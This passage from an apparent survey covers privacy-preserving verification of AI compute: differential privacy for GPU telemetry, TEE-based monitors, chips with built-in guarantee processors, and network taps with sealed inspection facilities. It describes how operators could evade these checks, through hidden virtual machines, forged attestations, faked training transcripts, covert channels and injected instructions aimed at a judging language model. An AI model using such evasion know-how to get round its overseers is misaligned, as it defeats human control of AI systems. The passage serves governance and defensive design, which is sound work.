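Penrose doesn't blur its totals, so a chip maker that knew every contribution except one could find the last by subtraction. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it. *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on combining data from many devices, gives the standard definition. A method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

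Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including one person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the record was in the data could become at most 23% sure after seeing the result.

McDougall and colleagues considered differential privacy and rejected it. In their experiments, the noise it adds made the histograms less useful, and they couldn't plan for the noise because they didn't know in advance what the distributions would look like. They also argue that encryption and Tor already protect users, and that counts with no other details attached give an attacker little to link to other data. Their paper is wrong to say elsewhere that the encryption ensures differential privacy. Encryption hides the separate histograms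 but doesn't change the total, and an exact total can't satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

A rough calculation shows why noise is a problem for them. If the 2,000 simulated applications were equally popular, the fleet would send about 144 histograms a day for each one. Together they would hold 1.44 million samples, or an average of 11,250 per bin. A single histogram contains 10,000 samples, so hiding its presence at ε = 1 with the usual kind of noise would change each bin by 10,000 on average, which is almost as large as the average count.

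Noise ruins a total when a few contributors make up most of it. A defender of differential privacy could reply that this is when users need the noise, because an exact total would reveal a lot about each of them. For an application 100 times as popular, the same noise would change an average bin by less than 1%. The chip maker could publish nearly exact detail for popular applications and use fewer, wider bins for the rest.

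The defender could also object to where the noise is added. McDougall and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which every user adds noise before sending anything. *Cryptε* (Roy Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the error in a count of *n* people is then at least about √*n*/ε, compared with about 1/ε when a central server adds noise once. For 100,000 people, the local error is about 300 times larger.

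The central method normally requires a server that can read everyone's data, but additive encryption removes that requirement. Penrose's aggregation server could encrypt a random number and multiply the result into each encrypted total. In the toy example, the server would represent noise of −2 as 33, because the numbers wrap round at 35. The total of 7 would become 7 + 33 = 40, which the chip maker would decrypt as 5. The server could add the noise without knowing the total, and the chip maker would not know how much noise was added.

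Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built a similar system with two servers that must not collude. On about 30,000 records, it was about as accurate as the central method and 50 times more accurate than the local one. To keep one server from having all the noise values, each user can add a small share of the noise before encrypting. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) uses this approach to match the central method's accuracy, even if the server and a minority of users are dishonest.

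Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, tested the effect of adding noise in a working system at Meta that collects histograms from nearly 100 million Android phones. With central noise at ε = 1, the results were almost indistinguishable from those without noise. This is good evidence that detailed histograms can stay accurate when noise is added, but the fleet was 1,000 times larger than the one simulated for Penrose.

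Differential privacy would still protect a large AI developer poorly, because noise that hides one histogram is too small to hide the thousands that such a company sends. The ε values also add up over repeated reports. If a user contributes every day for a week at ε = 1, the combined ε is 7, which means that the user's data could make a given result about 1,100 times as likely.

### Where the protection weakens

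**Collusion.** Penrose depends on the aggregation server not giving individual histograms to the chip maker, whose key can decrypt them as well as the totals. If it did, Tor would still hide the senders' addresses. Adding noise to the totals wouldn't protect the individual histograms, because differential privacy protects only the published output and not the data on a server, as NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains. A government with authority over both organizations could order them to cooperate.

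**Known models.** Anyone who has a public model can run it, compute its fingerprint and recognize that fingerprint in the data. McDougall and colleagues accept this because a chip maker would learn how much people use the model but not who they are.

Hashes of runs of eight kernels offer private applications more protection. With about 10,000 publicly available kernels, there are 10^32 possible runs of eight, and all the world's Bitcoin miners together would need more than 3,100 years to try every one, according to the Penrose paper. But real programs use very few of these runs. A model that repeats the same block of 50 kernels contains only about 50 different runs, and an attacker could collect common runs from public software and look for their hashes. Hashes that can measure similarity also carry information about the input, a weakness that Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) found in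 two other systems in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that developers add secret text to their kernel names before hashing them. This would hide the names, but the histograms could still reveal which model was running. In the researchers' measurements, the peak activity of the tensor cores while a model processed its prompt ranged from 11% for GPT-OSS-20B to 64% for Llama-3-405B. The chip maker could compare a decrypted total with its own measurements of open models, even without knowing the kernel names.

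**Small groups.** A total that covers only one user reveals that user's data. Srinivas and colleagues' system withholds any bin with too few contributors, and Penrose could do the same with its totals. But Penrose's server can't easily count contributors, because Tor makes 50 messages from one GPU look the same as one message from each of 50 GPUs. The GPUs would need a way to prove that they are separate GPUs without revealing which ones they are.

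This affects the largest developers most. At the average kernel length in the tests, a private training run on 10,000 busy GPUs would send about 290,000 histograms a day under a fingerprint that nobody else used. The chip maker would learn that someone had started a very large new program, roughly when it started, and how intensively it used each part of the chip. Few companies own that many GPUs, so the chip maker could probably guess from its sales records which one was running it.

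### What fleet statistics can tell a regulator

Penrose's totals could show overall patterns of AI use, such as how quickly people are adopting a particular open model or how much of the fleet's work uses low-precision arithmetic. A government could use this information to decide where to set a threshold, without needing data on any one company.

The same totals can't show that a particular cluster broke a rule. If a million GPUs report, a secret training run on 10,000 of them changes the fleet's average by at most one percentage point. A suspicious new fingerprint might reveal that the run exists, but Tor hides where it is. An operator could also conceal a run by declining to take part or by sending invented histograms, since anyone can encrypt numbers with the public key. McDougall and colleagues suggest that GPUs could sign their readings anonymously, which would prove that a reading came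 from a genuine chip without revealing which one.

A regulator could use the same encryption without the anonymity. Each GPU in a named cluster would encrypt its count of operations and sign the result. An independent server would multiply the encrypted counts, and the regulator would decrypt only the cluster's total. Applying TEEcorrelate's approach chip by chip would let the regulator average thousands of separately blurred reports, and this design would prevent that.

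The customer would have to trust the server not to give the regulator the separate encrypted counts, because the regulator could decrypt them. The regulator would have to trust the server to include every chip's count and nothing else, because multiplying in an encrypted negative number would lower the total. An auditor could check the server's work by repeating the multiplication, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor too, because it would also hold the separate encrypted counts.

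## Running the monitor inside protected hardware

Several researchers propose using a trusted execution environment (TEE), rather than a separate server, to hide each chip's count from the regulator. A monitoring program inside the TEE could examine everything, including the weights, training data and code, but would release only a short verdict, such as "no unreported training".

Such a monitor could detect things that coarse telemetry can't, such as which data a developer used. But a breach would also harm the customer more, because someone who breaks into the TEE gets the model itself, whereas a stolen log of power readings gives only clues about its architecture.

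### From a locked program to a signed verdict

An inspection takes five steps:

1. The processor measures the monitor. It hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the result with the hash so far, so that one final value covers them all. It signs this value together with a fresh random number from the customer, who compares it with the value for the code that both sides approved.
2. The customer releases a key. The monitor creates a temporary pair of keys inside the TEE and puts the public one in the signed statement. The customer uses it to encrypt the key to its own files, so only that copy of the monitor can open them.
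3. The monitor decrypts the files and inspects them, for example by counting operations or repeating part of a calculation.
4. The monitor signs its verdict and sends it out.
5. The TEE shuts down. The processor kept the monitor's memory encrypted with a key that never left the chip, so erasing that key makes anything left behind unreadable.

The customer can't watch the deletion, so it has to rely on having read the monitor's code and found nothing that saves or sends the files.

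*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to safety tests. The model, the test program and the test data go into a TEE, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public register. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The fine-tuning runs on ordinary GPUs at full speed and produces cryptographic commitments. Afterwards, a program in a TEE reads the model's parameters, repeats selected parts of the calculation and reports only whether the results match the commitments.

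### Keeping three parties' secrets apart

The most detailed public design for this kind of separation is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It covers inference, where the model owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide the prompts, and a third party may run the servers.

The model owner stores the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to a program with the right attestation. The user's device makes the same check and encrypts the prompt so that only this program can read it. The operator starts the program and passes encrypted files in and out. The program decrypts the weights and prompts only inside the TEE.

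Whether the secrets stay protected then depends on what the program does with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all the parties to be able to read its source code, which must contain no secrets of its own. But if only one party compiles the code, that party could add a leak in the process. To guard against this, they prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the resulting files are identical.

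The key server needs to be secured as carefully as the program. If the model owner keeps it in an account with the same cloud company, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. For especially dangerous models, the designers suggest keeping the key server offline except when the program needs it. A customer could do the same between inspections.

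A regulator's monitor could run in the same TEE, with its code open to everyone, but developers could then study the code to find ways around the monitor. The regulator might keep test questions secret by loading them as encrypted data, as a user loads a prompt. The other parties could then no longer see everything the monitor checks for.

### What a TEE can and can't prove

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether such a monitor could enforce an international agreement. Z wrote it as a technical governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

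Optimism about this approach rests largely on its commercial use. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already run AI services in TEEs and have published their designs. The user's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, and an auditor could make the same check without seeing anyone's conversations. The program in the TEE could also include safety filters, access controls and a log of the computing power it used. Gloria Z argues that governments would find it easier to build on products companies already want to sell than to force companies to adopt a separate system.

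Adoption is uneven. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a confidential inference service. It also says that companies could meet a legal requirement for one within two to three years by adapting existing technology. Ansari judges that TEEs on AI chips still need research before regulators can rely on them to attest to workloads.

An attestation covers only what the processor measured. If a setting in an unmeasured file turns off the safety filter, the signed value stays the same. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's system. The measurement also describes the software at launch, so it doesn't reflect changes made by an intruder who later takes over the operating system.

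A larger problem is that a perfect attestation says nothing about the rest of the machine. The operator can start a second virtual machine with no monitor in it, and the TEE's isolation prevents the first from seeing the second. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations a second.

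At that rate, the hidden work would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Real training runs don't use a chip's full speed, so it might take most of a year.

Closing this gap requires accounting for nearly all of the computing power in the building. The tightest limit in the power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues left 5.9% of a chip's capacity unexplained, almost six times the share in this example. Performance counters would be more exact, but confidential mode turns them off. Gloria Z suggests combining power and network readings, surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory, and repeated calculations, but says the problem has no settled solution.

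Hardware that physically can't break a rule would avoid many of these difficulties. A network cable can't carry more data than its bandwidth allows, whatever software the operator installs. Similarly, a chip with one model's weights built into its metal could run only that model. Gloria Z raises this idea but finds it too restrictive for AI, because developers release new models often and each would need its own manufacturing process. The analysis's proposed remedy is open hardware, meaning chips whose designs anyone can inspect. Open security components such as OpenTitan already exist, and some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

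### The cost on Nvidia's Blackwell chips

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows AI work by running the same jobs with it on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
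| Inference on one GPU, modified software | About 1% |
| Inference with a large model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic itself is hardly any slower. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between the chips. Each time the processor tells a GPU to start a kernel, the encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. One program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added

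185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. In a synthetic test, bundling all of a step's kernels into one command reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Training slows down more because software can't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs. A slowdown of 10 to 13% would add six to eight days to a 60-day run. Training one model with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. The largest runs might slow down even more, because confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data for another server has to pass through both servers' main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this effect or test whether the protection is secure.

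A company serving chatbots could therefore accept confidential mode fairly easily. A developer training across thousands of servers has more reason to prefer AFTUNE's approach, which leaves the main computation outside the TEE.

### Building the monitor into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with a built-in monitor. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a much simpler chip through which all data enters and leaves. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor might only issue certificates about past work, or also block work that breaks a rule.

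*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how such processors could measure a training run spread over many chips. Adding up the chips' running totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The true total is 3,000, but if A added B's running total to its own, it would get 5,000. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and attach the list to the data it sends. A list covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. At the end, the processors could reduce the list to one signed claim, such as that the run used less than 10^26 operations.

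A developer could try to hide a large run by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back later disguised as ordinary data. One defence is to let outside data in only after an auditor has inspected samples of it, but this would expose some of the training data. Another is to hold large amounts of outside data for three months before letting it in, which is inconvenient but reveals nothing to an auditor. If each run were limited to 10^26 operations, a run ten times that size would have to be split into ten parts with nine waits between them, which would take more than two years.

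For less precise rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the protected hardware could check the logs for disguised work. If the model wrongly flagged a developer, the developer might clear itself without revealing its real program by producing a harmless one that triggered the same flag.

The design is meant to protect privacy by keeping details on the device and letting the owner decide whether to send the certificate to anyone. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, applies the same idea to proving that a model has passed a safety evaluation. David Dalrymple's original concept went further. Chips would enforce the rules themselves and report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't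 detect malicious intent, for example, and early devices would need physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large data centres by 2027. They also estimated that chips with a built-in monitor would displace other chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Adding the parts to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card, might take two to four years if it proved straightforward.

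### Attacks on protected hardware

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest TEE protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another inexpensive device that can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and can forge attestation evidence on Intel's.

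Some attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's protection that can also forge attestations, and *SKYFALL* shows another way for software to extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines. Attestation can also mislead a customer when the TEE is intact. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer believes it is connected to the one it checked. The flaw affected WhatsApp's private AI system.

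These attacks threaten both sides of a monitoring agreement. A stolen key could expose the customer's model, and a forged attestation could let a dishonest operator sign any verdict it chose.

Intel and AMD reply that their products don't claim to prevent physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek. That is reasonable for a cloud company that can keep intruders out of its server rooms, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the building's owner of cheating. Petrie and Aarne accept that monitoring software in today's TEEs is probably not secure against sophisticated operators with unrestricted physical access, but think it may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Seals, cameras and inspections would make tampering with thousands of machines riskier. Gloria Z adds that a long list of known flaws doesn't prove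 that the approach can't work, since complex systems always have bugs and engineers can fix many of them.

### Trusting the chip maker

Even an unbroken TEE requires trust in its manufacturer, which installs and certifies the chips' secret keys. Anyone who obtained those keys, or could certify new ones, could produce a valid attestation for a monitor that never ran. A government could order a manufacturer in its territory to help forge attestations. Gloria Z counts this among the hardest problems and thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to depend on companies from a single country.

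To avoid relying on one manufacturer, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and accepting the majority result. A single dishonest manufacturer couldn't fake that result, though its processor might still be able to disrupt the chip. Another possibility is to derive each chip's key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip or its enclosure, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to choose and install it.

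Rival states may still not find a chip they both trust. This matters a great deal for the proposal, because Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see its most distinctive advantages in international governance. The proposed solution is to publish the design, let each state pick finished chips at random and take them apart, and monitor the factories. Petrie and colleagues admit that the first system wouldn't be fully trustworthy, because nobody would have supervised the production of its chips. States that can't wait for a new generation of chips could choose a design that doesn't need trusted chips but requires more on-site inspection.

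### Verdicts that give away too much

A one-word verdict can reveal a secret if the verifier can keep asking questions. Suppose a developer wants to hide the size of a training run, and the verifier knows only that it used between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The verifier asks whether the run used less than 10^25. It then asks about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After nine answers, it knows the size to within 1%.

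The same method works for the number of layers, the batch size or the share of medical text in the training data. An architecture that takes 300 bytes to describe contains at most 2,400 bits, so someone could recover it with 2,400 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, but would learn very little from ten questions a year.

The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and write them into the monitor's code. A new question then changes the code's measurement, and the customer can refuse to release its key. This protection fails if the verifier can enter a question's threshold as an input that the measurement doesn't cover.

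The message carrying the verdict also needs to contain no hidden data. Many signature methods include a random number, which a dishonest monitor could replace with part of the model. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message prevents this. A physical limit would also help, as with the network cable. If the TEE's only output channel carried 100 bits a day, a compromised monitor would need about 30 million years to send out a 140-gigabyte model, though it could still leak a short secret within weeks.

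### How a private monitor could become an ordinary one

The civil-liberties objection is that a software update could make a monitor with access to everything report everything. A government might first require a program that reads every prompt but reports only how much computing power the service used. After a terrorist attack, it could order the program changed to report suspicious conversations. The chips, the access and the legal duty to run the monitor would already be in place. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which collects far less, was optional at first, but Nvidia now requires it for foreign neoclouds.

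Supporters of protected monitoring also worry about surveillance. Gloria Z calls mass surveillance, justified as a "freedom tax" for AI safety, one of the most worrying possible outcomes and argues that TEEs offer a way to avoid it. If officials can check that a service applies its safety rules, they have less reason to demand users' conversations. The public could also use attestation to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

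Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no government could use the system for its own political ends. They also point out that determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance, and that chips that verify claims but do not enforce rules would give those states no new power to coerce anyone.

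Requiring approval from several states protects people only against aims those states don't share. Governments that disagree on most other issues might all want to know who is asking an AI system how to organize a protest. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that small changes to a settings file could need fewer votes than a new program. If that file contained the list of forbidden subjects, a small change could greatly widen the surveillance.

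Dalrymple's original concept would have prevented this by making the chips reject any future rule that required them to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this is possible with early versions. Engineers would have to define "reporting" so precisely that a chip could recognize it in any program, and put the check in a layer of software that nobody could change, even to fix a mistake. The governments that write the rules might also decline to limit themselves. Petrie and colleagues prefer a chip that only verifies claims and never forces its owner to install an update, though a government could still compel the owner by law to install one.

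Attestation makes it harder to change the monitor secretly. If every approved version of the monitor is public, a user's device can refuse to send a prompt to a version it doesn't recognize, and outsiders can read the new code to see what it reports. That protects users who can switch to another service, but not those in a country that requires the same monitor on every chip.

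## Hashing a data centre's traffic and checking samples in a sealed facility

Some researchers have designed inspection systems for rival states that share no trusted chip maker, in which each side relies only on chips it made itself. While the work is running, the operator hands over hashes of its records, which commits it to those records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will check. The operator later opens a random few inside a guarded facility that releases little more than a verdict.

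### Logging a model's weights during training

The approach began with Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a way to check large training runs. Every AI chip would occasionally hash the weights in its memory and store the hash in a log. The developer would save a transcript of the run, including the data, code, settings and snapshots of the weights along the way. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for each hash.

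Inspectors would test a transcript by repeating short stretches of the training and checking whether one snapshot led to the next. They would do this on a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, so they could learn whether the run followed the rules without taking the weights away.

Researchers have since found ways to cheat at the repetition step. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that does no training and instead copies in weights the operator prepared earlier. An inspector who ran that code again would get exactly the right snapshots. An operator could also join parts of two runs. The only discrepancy would then be at the join, which a random sample would probably miss.

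Inspectors can make such tricks harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, and by checking that the model has memorised its most recent training data. A random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way. Nobody yet knows which set of checks would rule out every forgery.

The scheme also depends on the chips keeping accurate logs. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier might insist on replacing insecure chips, and that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Later proposals therefore move the recording into separate devices that fit around existing chips.

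### Recording traffic at the boundary

One such device is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between neighbouring chips would capture the most data, but they might have to copy a terabyte a second from a single link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead places the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world, because traffic there is much lighter. If 100,000 GPUs generated 200 million tokens a second and sent each token in its own 200-byte message, the whole cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second.

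A user's request arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The request then passes through a tap, which hashes it and sends the verifier only the hash. The answer also passes through a tap on its way out. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys for later.

The tap hashes packets in groups of a fixed size, regardless of where one answer ends and the next begins. Suppose each packet carries one token and each group contains 150 packets. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The other 40 tokens go into the next hash. The operator stores the data with an index of which answers each hash covers, so that it can reassemble the right 150 packets if the verifier asks about them.

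An operator that sent out the results of secret work would therefore leave hashes that it couldn't explain. To avoid this, it might hide information outside the contents of its messages. For example, each internet connection uses a port number, which the computer opening the connection can choose freely. A choice between ports 5000 and 5001 can carry one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

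Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, because it could use them to send a message. Each side picks a number and publishes a commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers. The device combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

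### Who builds and inspects the taps

The verifier owns the processor that computes the hashes, because it needs to know that they are correct. This means a foreign government's device can read users' decrypted text. To protect itself, the operator controls everything the device sends out.

An optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator an exact copy of the processor's output. The operator computes the same hashes from its own data and checks that the stream contains nothing else. A rigged processor might still leak data through tiny changes in the timing or colour of its light, so the operator's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them with a different laser and different timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment hasn't altered the hashes.

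*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, proposes that each side distrust every chip it didn't make itself, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts, such as splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. Either side could remove one of these parts without notice and take it to a laboratory.

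This arrangement suits the United States and China, which can both make modest chips at home, better than it suits a country with no chip factories. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that all parties share one simple design, with safeguards like those proposed for guarantee processors. That might suit more countries, but they would have to trust the inspections.

### From a declaration to a verdict

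The hashes don't show what kind of data they cover. The operator therefore declares this in a manifest, for example that a certain series of hashes covers the answer to a certain request. The operator can give the verifier a version with only broad labels and keep the details for the inspection.

Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choices into the inspection facility through a one-way link. Cankaya would put this facility inside the operator's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The operator supplies the data behind the chosen hashes, along with the model and a record of how it ran. Computers in the facility hash the data again and compare the results with the original hashes. If the data is missing or the hashes don't match, the operator fails the check.

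The computers then run the declared work again to see whether it produces the same output. An honest operator may fail this test, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can affect how it rounds them. On a machine that rounds to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Cankaya argues that the facility can reproduce the output exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the GPU processed together.

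The facility can do the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs that the verifier doesn't trust. A small, simple computer belonging to the verifier gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the output that the operator declared, so a sabotaged GPU can't just repeat that output.

Matching output shows that the operator described the work truthfully, but the work may still break a rule. Some rules are easy to check, such as a requirement that the model be on an approved list. For others, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns, Cankaya suggests that a language model inside the facility could read the sampled text and judge whether it breaks the rule. The text might contain instructions meant to fool that model, and researchers have not yet shown that such a model can resist a determined state.

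If the checks pass, the verifier receives only confirmation of the hashes it asked about. If a check fails, the facility can report which hashes cover the suspicious data. A faulty memory chip or a bug could also cause a failure, so the two sides need to agree in advance how to investigate failures and how much more the operator must disclose. The draft does not specify that procedure.

### How many records to check

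Sampling keeps the cost of re-running work low. If a share *p* of the records is false, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
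|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly affects how many checks are needed to detect cheating. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day. Checking 300 a day would mean opening only one request in 57 million, but would still probably reveal cheating that affected 1% of requests.

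But 1% of 17 billion requests is 170 million. An operator that cheated on 0.01% could process 1.7 million secret requests a day with a 3% chance of being caught each day. The chance of detection rises to 95% over 100 days of checks, so sampling works much better against a long programme than a brief one.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false record they open. If they notice only half, the 95% falls to 78%. Opening more records does little to help a verifier that can't recognize forgeries such as the copied weights.

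Cankaya expects even a modest chance of detection to deter states, because a state that wants to look compliant has to avoid detection every time. Deterrence also depends on the consequences of being caught, and a state might take the risk if it thought it could blame any mismatch on a technical fault.

### Keeping the facility sealed

The facility needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's computers inside it handle models and users' text directly. Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves the facility unless their results agree. The sets need different hardware and mostly different software, because a flaw shared by all three would defeat the comparison.

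Arms-control researchers have built simpler systems of this kind for nuclear warheads. One of them, CIVET, analyses a warhead's radiation and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. But after three decades of work, both sides trust the field's electronics only for very simple tasks, far simpler than running a language model.

The verifier's computers could leak information even through an approved output. If one of them deliberately disagreed with the others, it would block the verdict, and the verifier would learn one bit from its absence. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

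People working in the facility could also leak information. In Baker and colleagues' version, the operator controls the surrounding rooms, blocks radio signals, supervises the verifier's staff and checks that nobody carries out a storage device. An operator might also require inspectors from different backgrounds to watch one another. Bribery could still defeat these controls, but Baker and colleagues point out that a company already accepts that risk with its own staff.

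An insider who got past the controls could learn much more than the sampling figures suggest. Inspectors may open only one user request in 57 million, which protects nearly all users, but rerunning even that one requires bringing the model's weights, the developer's most valuable secret, into the facility. Training data is less exposed than the weights but more exposed than user requests, because repeating a short stretch of training requires only the data from that stretch.

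Cankaya's long-term alternative would replace the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a result is correct without seeing the private data behind it. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules.

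Most such systems hide the weights but require the operator to publish the architecture. They also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't exactly match a GPU's rounding. For now, a developer that wants to hide its architecture would be better off with a sealed facility, if it can trust the seal.

### What the hashes reveal

Short messages are the easiest to recover from their hashes by guessing. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read every answer.

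Longer sequences of tokens are much harder to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues consider a verifier with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, about as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the verifier could try every six-token sequence in less than an hour and a half. Trying every ten-token sequence would take about 160 million years. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

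However, length doesn't protect predictable data. A standard refusal message may be much longer than ten tokens and still be easy to guess, unless the packet also contains something unpredictable, such as an exact time. Similarly, if an operator downloaded a public file such as an open model, the verifier could hash its own copy in the same way and look for matches, although other traffic mixed into the same groups would make this harder. The usual defence is to add a secret random number before hashing, but Cankaya and colleagues don't include one.

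The number of hashes also reveals how much data crosses the boundary. A verifier could see when a service is busy, how fast it is growing and when it fails, all of which would interest a competitor. Sending the hashes in batches would hide the exact times but not the daily total. The operator could hide the total by adding filler traffic, but would then have to store and explain the filler too.

Large files would stand out because they produce many hashes. If a developer moved a finished model with 70 billion 16-bit weights out of the cluster in full-sized packets of 1,500 bytes, with 100 packets to a hash, the transfer would produce about 930,000 hashes. The verifier could estimate the model's size from this count without inspecting any of the traffic, and the manifest would make this easier by labelling the series as a file transfer.

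The hash stream reveals far less about how a model works inside than a side channel at the chip does. It contains no readings of individual layers, and the steps of a training run stay within the boundary. It mainly reveals business information, such as how many customers a company serves and when it releases a model.

**The operator's archive.** To answer the verifier's later challenges, the operator must keep everything that crossed the boundary for as long as the agreement requires. For the cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The verifier never sees this archive, but a thief who broke into it, or a government that ordered the operator to open it, could read all the user conversations it holds. Many users might prefer a service that deletes their conversations.

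### Ways to get results past the taps

The taps make it harder to send out the results of secret computation, but they don't prevent the computation itself. They therefore work best against activities that produce a lot of data, such as training a model to use elsewhere.

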